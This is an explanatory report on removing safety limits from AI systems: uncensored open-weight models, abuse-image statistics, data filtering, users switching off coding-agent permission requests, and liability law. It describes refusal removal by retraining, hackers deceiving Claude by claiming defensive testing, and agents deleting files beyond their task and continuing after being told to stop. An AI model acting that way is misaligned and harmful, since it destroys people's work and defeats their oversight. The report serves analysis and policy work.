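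Some users would be harder hit than others by losing access to an uncensored model. A business that has built its product on one would have to rebuild it, and a security team in the middle of an attack can't spend hours rewording requests that a model refuses. Someone who talks to a role-play character every evening may be strongly attached to it. Lee and colleagues did not ask about attachment, and nobody seems to have surveyed a representative sample of people who use uncensored models.

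Many forum members like local models because running one makes them less dependent on a company. A model on the user's own disk changes only when the user changes it. One member complained that unannounced changes to a hosted model had broken their work. The Tesla owner who lost his traffic-light feature to an update had a similar problem.

### Copies that the maker cannot recall

A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse, cut off a customer, strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which argues against releasing the weights of the most capable systems, points out that the developer loses these powers over every downloaded copy. Whoever holds a copy can alter it, build it into other software and pass it on without the developer knowing.

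In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Later that year it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which now has over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face. If that model had a similar fault, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but Casper and colleagues note that there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

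Makers of physical products keep more control than developers of open-weight models. Tesla could remove Full Self-Driving from a car overnight, and Medtronic could at least offer to replace its insecure pumps, which will eventually wear out anyway. A model file doesn't wear out, though it becomes outdated. Someone who wants the most capable uncensored model has to wait for a developer to release new weights and then for somebody to remove the refusals. Automation has probably shortened the second wait.

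Taking a model off a website makes it harder to find, which may deter casual users, but it does not remove copies on people's own disks or on other sites. One of the three accounts that made most of the repackaged models has disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data, along with the account's 936 copies. 10a Labs believes that versions of them survive elsewhere. That is very likely for popular models, although 10a Labs does not report how many of the 936 can still be found.

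The developer of an open-weight model also learns less about the model's mistakes. A company that hosts a model can see which requests the model refuses, and can loosen a refusal that stops students from defending a network. When people run the model on their own machines, the developer hears about such problems only if they report them. If the developer then releases a version with better-judged refusals, it reaches only the users who choose to install it, and those who have already removed the refusals have little reason to.

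## Harm from modified models, and what developers, hosts and lawmakers did

Nobody can recall an altered model, but this matters only if people use it to do harm. The best public evidence that they do concerns images. For text models, researchers have found services on sale and tested which requests a model will answer, but they have tied few crimes to an altered copy. What the alteration added also matters, because some offenders could have done the same with an unaltered model or a photo editor.

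### Abuse images of children

British law bans realistic AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds such material and works to get it removed, assessed 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos in 2025 (IWF, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse*). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. The most serious legal category accounted for 65% of the AI videos, compared with 43% of videos made without AI (Jacques, 2026, *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*).

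The IWF assessed 6,310 AI-made images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). Growth was less steady than this comparison suggests. *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (IWF, 2026) puts the 2025 total for images and videos together 14% above the 2024 total. This implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them still images, so the number of still images must have fallen by roughly a third in 2025 while the number of videos multiplied. Even so, 6,310 images in six months is well above the 2024 rate. The counts also depend on where the IWF's analysts look.

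Real children are among the victims. Some models learn from photographs of past abuse, which harms the survivors again. Some offenders also fake images of children they know or have found online. Report Remove, a British service that helps children get sexual images of themselves taken down, received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. By the end of June, 268 reports of suspected fakes had led to action over confirmed abuse material. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that some of the fakes may have been made with ordinary photo editing.

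The IWF's figures do not separate images made with altered models from those made with unaltered or hosted ones. Hosted systems can cause similar harm. In January 2026 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into the social network X after reports that its chatbot, Grok, had produced sexualised images of real people, including children. The users had not altered any model. Still, altering a model probably contributes more to this kind of misuse than to any other, because the output is itself the crime and the offender needs no further skill, equipment or accomplice.

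### Models tuned to depict real people

Adults are targets too. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, examined the descriptions of image models on two public sharing sites and found almost 35,000 tuned to depict an identifiable person. People had downloaded these models nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Women were the targets of 96% of them. Some targets were celebrities, but others had fewer than 10,000 social media followers.

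Many descriptions indicated that the model was for sexual images, but the researchers did not collect the images people made with the models, so the number of victims is unknown. A model of a film star may also have harmless uses, such as parody.

In these cases the tuning gives the model a substantial new ability, because a general model has usually never learned the face of someone with a few thousand followers. It is less clear whether the tuning also removes a safety limit. It does so only if the original developer had tried to stop the model from making such pictures, and some developers of open image models had made little effort to.

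### Services built on uncensored text models

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of uncensored text models in crime. The researchers collected 17,104 models from Hugging Face, mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored", and traced which other models and training data each one came from. A program trained on labelled examples then classified 11,598 of them as uncensored. The researchers tested a sample of 84 with harmful requests and judged all 84 uncensored.

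The study used the word for any model without proper safeguards, including some that never had any, so its download figures are a poor measure of safeguard removal. Its averages imply about 179 million total downloads, and ten models account for nearly half. Several of those ten are base models, which their developers published before training them to refuse anything. The second most "liked" model on the list is R1 1776, which Perplexity altered to discuss Chinese politics.

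Lin and colleagues then looked for products that used these models. They began with 853 web services in online directories that list AI tools. They could identify the models behind only 65 of the services, and 52 of those used at least one uncensored model. On GitHub they found 229 programs that did. The researchers classed the following uses as malicious, and some services had more than one:

| Use | Web services (of 52) | GitHub programs (of 229) |
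|---|---|---|
| Sexual role-play | 37 | 11 |
| Sexual stories | 8 | 3 |
| Hacking or malicious code | 10 | 0 |

Much of what the table counts is not a crime, because sexual fiction about adults is legal in many countries. But one paid role-play service with more than 14,000 active users had reportedly hosted scenarios of child sexual abuse. The service banned these scenarios and began removing them, but some users disguised new ones. On GitHub, 14 of the 229 programs (6%) fell into a malicious category, and Lin and colleagues thought most of the rest had benign purposes. 10a Labs used a different definition of malicious and put the share at 25% in a later, larger collection.

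The researchers also searched three underground forums and found 32 listings about uncensored models. Twenty advertised services, and in the other 12, experienced users showed newcomers how to set up their own. The listings are good evidence that criminals want such models, but they don't show that anyone bought a service or used it successfully. The researchers did not count victims or losses.

Many of these people had alternatives to modified models. Of the 52 web services, 37 also offered restricted or closed models. Some sellers on the forums claimed to use an early open model that had no refusals to remove. Attackers have also used hosted models in serious attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations, after telling the model that they were doing defensive testing.

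An altered model mostly gives a criminal privacy and reliability. Anthropic could ban the hackers it caught, but the developer of an open-weight model would probably never have known about them.

### What tests of ability show

Lin and colleagues also measured how alteration changed the models' answers to 55 harmful requests. Retrained models answered 77.6% of them, compared with 20.6% for the models they came from. For models whose weights had been edited directly, the share rose from 12.5% to 68.0%. The researchers counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as an answer, even if it was rambling or useless. Two AI graders rated the harm in the answers at about 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, up from about 1.5 before alteration.

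These tests measure whether a model will answer harmful requests. Removing its refusals does not add any knowledge of chemistry or programming, so how much the model helps an offender depends on what information it could already provide and whether the offender can use that information.

Hong and colleagues (2026) measured that help in a trial with 153 novices in a real biology laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned participants to work with AI models or with the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed a core set of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Beginners in a laboratory, at least, evidently faced obstacles besides not knowing what to do.

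The result is reassuring, but only about nine people finished the whole set, so the trial could have missed even a doubling of the success rate. It did not compare models that refuse with models that don't, so it cannot show what removing refusals adds. It also did not test trained biologists, who might get more from the same advice, or an attempt to make a weapon. AI models have improved greatly since mid-2025. The trial is best read as a limit on how much those models helped those participants, and it has no bearing on fraud or abuse images, which require no laboratory.

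### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals can expose knowledge already in its weights, so a developer can try to keep that knowledge out. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch and filtered the training text for some of them.

The filter first used a keyword list to flag documents that contained at least two suspect terms. More than 90% of documents passed without further checks. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document. In a milder version, used for the last part of the training, a second program checked the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

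The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge. On one of the two tests of dangerous biology, they did no better than chance. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models substantially resisted this through 10,000 steps of retraining, more than ten times as many as models with the best existing safeguards, which developers add after the main training. Those safeguards wore off quickly even when the researchers retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

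The method has several weaknesses:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in front of it, for instance through a search tool. A second kind of safeguard helped with this, but no combination held when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the information.
- Filtering works less well against bad behaviour than against knowledge. Models that other researchers had trained without toxic text did not reliably resist attempts to make them toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because insulting someone requires no rare facts.
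- The models were small and well behind the best of their size, and the researchers tested them with multiple-choice questions. On the original version of the test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, when guessing among four options should score 25%. The researchers removed many of the questions that could be gamed, but a multiple-choice score still says little about practical help.

Retraining for ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and someone who can do that can usually continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good text would be harder to get than computing power, since the public dataset and tests they relied on had cost more than $200,000 to produce.

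Leaving knowledge out of a model's training is the only technical safeguard discussed here that still works after copies have spread, because every copy lacks that knowledge. But it protects only until somebody succeeds in adding the knowledge, because that person can publish the modified model for everyone else to download.

The Chinese developer Moonshot applied the idea to hacking in Kimi K3.1 Pro. It released the model in October 2026 and published the weights in November. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

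The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, which is a real sacrifice for a company that competes on ability. Yet the model kept about five-sixths of its improvement over its predecessor, probably because hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Dangerous biology seems to depend more on particular facts. The scores don't show how much retraining would restore the lost ability, which matters most now that anyone can download the weights.

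Leaving attack material out of a model's training data can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face was broken into, it used a Chinese open-weight model to analyse attack code, and a model trained without such material may be worse at that job.

### Testing the altered version before release

Before releasing the gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make them. It retrained a model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, then compared it with other models (Wallace et al., *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

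Even after this, it did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. It may have been slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models, but not by enough to change much. OpenAI counted these results in favour of releasing the models.

This is a better test than checking whether the published version refuses harmful requests, since some users will certainly alter the model. But OpenAI was assessing its own product, and outsiders may later find better ways to retrain the model or give it better tools. Comparing a new model with those already available is also a problem, because each developer can truthfully say that its release adds little risk while the total risk rises substantially over several years.

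Such a test can prevent harm only if its results lead a developer to delay or cancel a release. After the release, an alarming result is useful only for warning governments and potential victims.

### Removal by hosts, and keeping weights closed

Hugging Face reviews models mainly when users report them, according to Lin and colleagues. Only 16.5% of the uncensored models they found carried a label saying the content was not for all audiences, and a label does not prevent a download. The researchers want hosts to screen uploads themselves. Their program was right about almost 99% of the labelled models, so automatic screening looks feasible. But it wrongly flagged some models with working safeguards, and an uploader could mislead it with a false description. A host would still have to decide whether to remove a model for writing horror stories.

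By the time a host removes a model, copies may exist elsewhere. Lin and colleagues found 3,826 of the models, about a third, on at least one of five other sharing sites. After one site banned models of real people in 2025, users put more than 5,000 of them on another, as 404 Media reported that July. Removal therefore probably works best on new models that have not yet spread.

Licences have been even less effective. Twenty-five of the 52 web services in the study charged for products built on models whose licences did not permit that use.

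A developer can avoid all this by keeping the weights private, as long as nobody steals them. Users can still trick a hosted model with clever wording. Researchers have also weakened hosted models' refusals through the retraining services some developers offer, but the developer can withdraw the altered version.

Withholding a model's weights affects everyone who has a good reason to run it privately. The benefit may also be temporary, since the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones and offenders may only have to wait for another company to publish something as good. That delay can still be useful if defenders spend it fixing weaknesses. Closing the next model doesn't stop people from using earlier ones they have already downloaded.

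### Britain's offence of having the tool

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply "child sexual abuse image-generators". The maximum sentence is five years in prison. According to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, the offence applies to companies as well as individuals, and the Act also targets AI tools for making intimate images.

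The offence was probably not in force in late August 2026, when the official text of the Crime and Policing Act still marked section 72 as "prospective", meaning that it had not started. The Act became law on 29 April. The law firm Kingsley Napley wrote in *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) that it would take effect on 29 June, but Dave (2026) wrote in *What does the Crime and Policing Act 2026 mean for schools* that the government would bring in different parts on different dates. In October, the news report *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) described adapting such models as already illegal. The official text is better evidence than a news summary, but ministers may have brought the offence into force since August.

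Once the offence is in force, police will be able to act against copies that developers and hosts cannot remove. If they find an image generator on a suspect's computer, they will be able to charge the suspect over the model even if they find no images. They will not need the developer's help, and the number of other copies will not matter. But they will have to find the suspect, and they may be unable to charge someone who adapts and shares a model from another country. The offence concerns tools for making abuse images, so it will not apply to most uncensored text models.

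The Act also addresses the risk that a company or charity commits a crime by testing whether a model can produce abuse images. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a power to let approved organisations possess image-generators for purposes such as testing. Developers could then look for the problem before they publish a model, while they can still fix it.

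The IWF wants the law to go further and require companies to build AI systems that cannot produce such images. In a poll published alongside its March report, 82% of British adults said the government should ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. For open-weight models, that duty would have to cover versions that users modify after release, whose behavior is much harder to guarantee than the original's.

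## AI agents whose users switch off permission requests

Users can usually stop an AI agent from asking for permission by changing a setting that its maker provides. To get a language model without refusals, they have to alter one or find a copy that someone else has altered.

An AI agent combines a language model with a program that carries out what the model proposes. When a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, the model proposes a step, such as reading a file or running a test. The program carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step. Zhong, Liao and colleagues point out in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) that one task can involve hundreds of file operations and commands. The agent runs them with the user's access to the computer, so it can generally delete whatever the user can.

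### Why agents ask, and what the switch changes

Agents ask for permission because they sometimes misjudge what people want. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases adapted from the company's incident log. One user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a program). The agent tried to delete branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own machine. When another user told it to cancel a job, it tried to delete the job with the closest name, which could have been someone else's.

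A permission request shows the user the proposed action and waits for an answer. Claude Code's manual setting requires approval for most actions that change files, run commands or reach the network. Another setting has a second AI model review actions instead of the user, and the most permissive one lets almost everything run unchecked. Microsoft's code editor offers a similar choice. Ramel (2026), in *Hands On with VS Code 1 111 Autopilot Preview*, calls its option to bypass approvals a "mute button" for security warnings.

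Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* recommends turning off permission requests only on isolated machines, which hold nothing the user would miss. With requests off, the program still blocks anything the user has explicitly forbidden and asks before certain dangerous deletions, although the user can turn off some of these deletion prompts too.

A user who switches off permission requests on an isolated machine is doing what the maker intended and has not removed a safety limit. Using the same setting on a laptop that holds the only copy of someone's work goes against the maker's written advice and is much closer to removing one. However, the maker weakened its own advice by building the switch, like the firms that delivered factory machines with a means of bypassing the guard.

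### How often people approve

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approved everything in advance more often as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. The data cover interactive sessions in late 2025 and early 2026 by people who had signed up after 19 September 2025.

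Anthropic thinks this reflects steadily growing trust. But part of the rise may come from which users remained in the sample. The study appeared on 18 February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have wanted fewer interruptions from the start.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (a turn is one stretch of work between instructions), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action, as beginners do, to watching the work and stepping in. But the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing information or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%), so the higher rate doesn't show that experienced users were catching dangerous actions.

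More recent figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) and from a survey by Salerno, Gao and colleagues, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). The survey's respondents were 115 software practitioners who use agents, recruited through professional contacts and social media, and 107 of them answered the questions about permissions.

| Population | Published | Measure | Share |
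|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code users | March 2026 | Permission requests approved | 93% |
| Claude Code users | August 2026 | Permission requests approved | 97% |
| Claude Code users | August 2026 | Proposed plans rejected | 39% |
| Interactive Claude Code sessions | August 2026 | Began with requests switched off | 25% |
| Surveyed practitioners | October 2026 | Say they read requests carefully | 47.7% |
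| Surveyed practitioners | October 2026 | Say they have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Surveyed practitioners | October 2026 | Say they approve by default | 20.6% |

Users can also switch off only some permission requests, by writing a standing rule that approves certain commands in advance. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written one, and many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly broad rules among a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users.

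Most users who switch off permission requests seem to find them a nuisance. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic, so they see many requests. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues in an interview that clicking every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a small study, 13 of the 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts.

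### What an approval is worth

Most permission requests are for harmless, routine commands, so an attentive user would approve nearly all of them. An approval rate of 97% therefore doesn't prove that users have stopped reading the requests. To test whether users notice harmful requests, researchers have to insert some deliberately.

Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous permission requests, using 1,053 paid testers who thought they were taking part in a general coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one harmless request on screen with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers refused only six of the commands that the reviewer missed,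 so adding human review to the automated reviewer would have helped very little.

The testers had less reason to be careful than most users, because they worked in a test environment with none of their own files at stake. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make the automated reviewer the default. Even so, a fall from 17% to 5% within a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit.

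Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each request takes five seconds to answer. At the testers' average detection rate, a user would spend roughly ten hours answering about 7,400 requests for every dangerous command stopped, and about six others would get through in that time. Those ten hours are wasted if a backup can undo the damage in ten minutes. They would be worth spending to protect the only copy of a year's work, but a check that misses six out of seven dangerous commands is far too unreliable for that.

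People judge permission requests better when the requests are few and easy to understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that participants who reviewed each action individually blocked roughly 60% of these. The agent overstepped far more often than real agents do, which probably helped keep participants alert.

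Another group in the study could set rules in advance to allow, ask about or forbid each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The requests gave them the chance to refuse overreaching actions, but they mostly didn't, and participants personally approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead.

### Lost files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. In 158 of them the harm had happened, and the rest described possible attacks or weaknesses. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290, or 28%. A similar share of Claude Code sessions, 25%, began with permission requests off. Comparing the two figures doesn't show whether switching requests off adds risk, because the reports cover 13 products and people don't file reports about sessions in which nothing went wrong.

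In one report, a user of Cursor, another coding agent, needed it to clear up duplicate files, but its protection against deletion blocked the job. The only workaround the user found was to disable the protection for every file. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Yan describes an incident in which a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued when she told it to stop. She had not switched off any safeguards. Her instruction was text that the model was supposed to follow, and no separate program enforced it.

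Two widely reported losses in 2026 are harder to classify. In August, Claude wiped a developer's 700-gigabyte home directory during a test of safeguards against deletion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. An automatic switch to a different model may have contributed. In September, Claude Code reportedly deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'I broke something'*). SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to the agent's handling of junctions, which are links that make one folder appear inside another.

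Neither explanation establishes whether the developer had switched off permission requests. The deletions ran at more than 450 a second, too fast for anyone to approve each one, but a single approved command can start them all. That speed also makes it risky to rely on interrupting the agent, because everything may be deleted while the user looks away for two minutes.

### Recoverable and irreversible tasks

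Whether it is reasonable to switch off permission requests depends mainly on whether the user can undo the worst thing the agent could do. A programmer who runs an agent without them on a copy of a project, with the original stored elsewhere, risks losing an afternoon's work. Someone who gives it the same freedom over family photographs with no backup is reckless, even if the agent has worked well for months. Zhong and colleagues found that 40% of the cases whose outcome they could establish were unrecoverable.

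A backup helps only if the agent can't reach it, and it can't reverse some kinds of harm, such as a mistakenly sent email or a leaked password. Other people may also bear the loss, for example when an agent deletes a company's customer records or a colleague's work. The user who switched off the requests may have had no right to take that risk for them.

Many practitioners already consider where an agent is running and what it would do when deciding whether to grant permission. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in an isolated environment, and 69.2% said they were less likely to let an agent delete files. Another 23.4% said they would never allow deletion.

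Irreversible actions also seem to be rare. In its February study, Anthropic had its Claude model classify nearly a million actions that customers' agents had taken through its public programming interface, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that asked permission only for irreversible actions would ask two or three times in 300 actions, few enough that people might read the requests. But these actions are hard to recognise, since the same command can be harmless in one folder and disastrous in another.

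### What makers have changed

Makers have tried to reduce permission requests without giving the agent unlimited power, for example by confining it to a separate working area. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* describes an area where the agent can change files in the open project but needs the user's approval to change other files or use the network. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that such an area cut Claude Code's requests by 84%. In a snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the permitted area. The other 720 would have interrupted somebody under manual approval, but an automated reviewer approved 713 of them.

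Confining an agent to a working area doesn't protect the files inside it. Only 42% of the harm that Zhong and colleagues studied reached beyond the project, so confinement alone would not have prevented most of it. They built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject it in the other three. The system requests the user's permission before the agent reads sensitive files, because a leak can't be undone.

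Anthropic's main response has been to replace most permission requests with automated review, which became the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. Among sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, the company found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. The comparison excludes sessions with no checks, so it can't show how much danger people add by switching everything off.

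Automated review makes mistakes too. An early version of Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* warns users to treat its reviewer as a convenience and "not a security boundary".

The new default can also help show why people switched off the requests. Anthropic says Gusto, a payroll company, adopted automated review because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks altogether. If most users who switched off the requests did so for the same reason, far fewer than 25% of sessions should now begin with every check off.

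## Who is legally responsible after a limit is removed

An agent that runs without asking for permission can delete a colleague's files as easily as its user's, which raises the question of who must pay for the loss. Few laws specifically address the removal of a safety limit. Different rules apply to changing a machine you own, selling the means to change it, publishing instructions or code, and using the changed machine around other people.

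Removing a safety limit, selling a device that removes it, and injuring someone afterward can have different legal consequences. An American driver who defeats a limit by hanging a weight on their own steering wheel probably breaks no federal vehicle rule, but the company that sold one such weight, the Autopilot Buddy, got a cease-and-desist letter. A driver who hits someone while reading a message is liable for the injury whether or not the weight was lawful. Criminal penalties aimed at owners, such as South Korea's for unlocking self-driving features or Britain's for possessing an abuse-image generator, seem to be the exception.

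### American rules on cars and medical devices

The rule that most obviously applies to a disabled car safeguard is section 30122 of the federal vehicle-safety law, *Making safety devices and elements inoperative* (2023). It forbids manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses from knowingly disabling certain safety equipment. It does not list owners, so an owner can disable an airbag at home without breaking this rule, though state traffic or inspection law may still forbid driving the car.

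The rule also applies only to equipment installed to comply with a federal safety standard, such as brakes and airbags. No such standard requires cars with partial automation to monitor the driver's attention, so even a dealer who switched the monitoring off might not break the rule. A business is exempt if it reasonably believes that nobody will use the vehicle, except for testing, while the equipment is off. The Transportation Secretary can add exemptions, and NHTSA has one for businesses that adapt cars for people with disabilities.

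These gaps explain why the Washington Post reported in 2023 that steering-wheel weights were not illegal. NHTSA can still act against whoever makes or sells an unsafe accessory, because its power over defective equipment doesn't depend on section 30122.

Medical-device law similarly treats building a system for yourself differently from distributing it to others. American law forbids putting an unauthorised device into interstate commerce, or altering a device while holding it for sale so that it no longer complies. A patient who connects their own pump to a program they built at home does neither. Someone who assembles the same system and ships it to a stranger may be distributing an unauthorised device, even if they charge nothing.

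The legal responsibility of people who publish the program is less clear. The FDA treats some software as a medical device, but it does not appear to have acted against the volunteers who publish Loop or OpenAPS, and no court has decided whether posting such code amounts to distributing a device. The volunteers insist that each user build the program, which probably helps them legally because they don't hand over a finished product.

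### Breaking a software lock

Removing a limit can violate copyright law even when safety rules don't apply to the owner. Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act forbids bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the software in a car or a pump. Buying the machine doesn't give the owner permission to break the lock.

Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. The current set dates from October 2024 and lasts until October 2027. It treats vehicles more generously than medical devices:

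| Machine | What an owner or patient may break a lock to do |
|---|---|
| Cars and other land vehicles | Diagnose, repair or lawfully modify a function; access the vehicle's operational data |
| Medical devices | Diagnose, maintain or repair the device; read data from the patient's own device |

The word "lawfully" means that the vehicle exemption does not excuse breaking other laws, including safety and emissions rules. The exemption also excludes programs accessed through a separate subscription, so it may not cover driving features that carmakers rent by the month.

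The medical exemptions let patients bypass a lock to read their own glucose data but do not mention modification. No exemption clearly covers a patient who bypasses a lock to change how a pump doses. This was mostly not a problem with the old Medtronic pumps, which accepted unsecured commands and so had little protection to break, but it is a problem with newer pumps that have encrypted connections. The Copyright Act's permanent exception for making programs work together might help, but its limits are uncertain.

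These exemptions cover only the act of breaking the lock. A separate ban on supplying the tools still applies, so an owner may be allowed to modify a car with a tool that nobody may legally sell. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court applied that ban to a website that had posted code for unlocking DVDs. The court accepted that code is speech, but held that Congress could restrict what the code does. Abbott relied partly on the same kind of argument in its takedown demand over the glucose app. Criminal penalties require a wilful violation for commercial advantage or private gain, so they don't apply to most hobbyists but can apply to people who sell unlocking devices.

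AI researchers also asked for an exemption, so that they could bypass the protections on generative AI models to study bias and other harmful behaviour. The Copyright Office recognised the value of the research but recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress refused it. The Office concluded that an exemption would not have removed the researchers' main obstacles, such as account bans and terms of service, because these did not come from copyright law's ban on bypassing such protections.

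The decision mainly concerned hosted models. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and retrains it to stop refusing does not have to break a digital lock. The retraining may breach the developer's licence, but a licence binds only those who accept it, and someone later defrauded with the model's help gains nothing from the breach.

### Europe's new liability rules

Product liability, which deals with compensation, changes across the European Union on 9 December 2026, when the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces rules from 1985. Member states must put it into national law by that date (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*, 2024). It covers products that reach the market from then on, so nearly every car, drone and pump now in use stays under the old rules.

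An injured person who sues under the directive must prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume some of what the person must prove where the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Compensation covers death, injury, damage to property and lost data, but not, for example, money lost to a fraudster who used an altered language model.

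Under European Union law, software now clearly counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or over a network. But the law excludes information, including "the mere source code of software", and free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. The volunteers behind an insulin program could therefore argue in their defence that they published only source code, or that they did so outside a commercial activity.

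Developers who give software away may still be liable for its defects. According to a chart by IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial activity. A company that gives its program away but sells the device it runs on would also have trouble arguing that its activity is not commercial. And a company that builds volunteers' free code into a product it sells is liable for defects in that code, although the volunteers are not.

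Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it commercially, becomes liable as its manufacturer. Product-safety rules define which changes are substantial. Where they set no threshold, a change is substantial if it both alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

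If a carmaker's risk assessment already lists drivers who disable the attention check, a seller could argue that the change was foreseen and therefore not substantial. If that argument succeeded, the carmaker would remain the car's only manufacturer. This could discourage carmakers from listing the risk, though other safety rules may require them to.

Private owners are mostly outside these provisions, because liability for a modification depends on supplying the product, or first putting it to use, in the course of a commercial activity. This condition applies even though DataGuidance, a legal information service, quotes a definition of "manufacturer" that includes someone who makes a product for their own use. A taxi firm that altered its own cars might be covered, but a person who alters the family car almost certainly isn't, and is liable under traffic law and the ordinary law of negligence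 instead.

### When changing an AI model makes someone its provider

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops it and places it on the market. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Providers must document how they trained the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, although providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation. Providers of models that pose systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, must also assess and reduce that risk.

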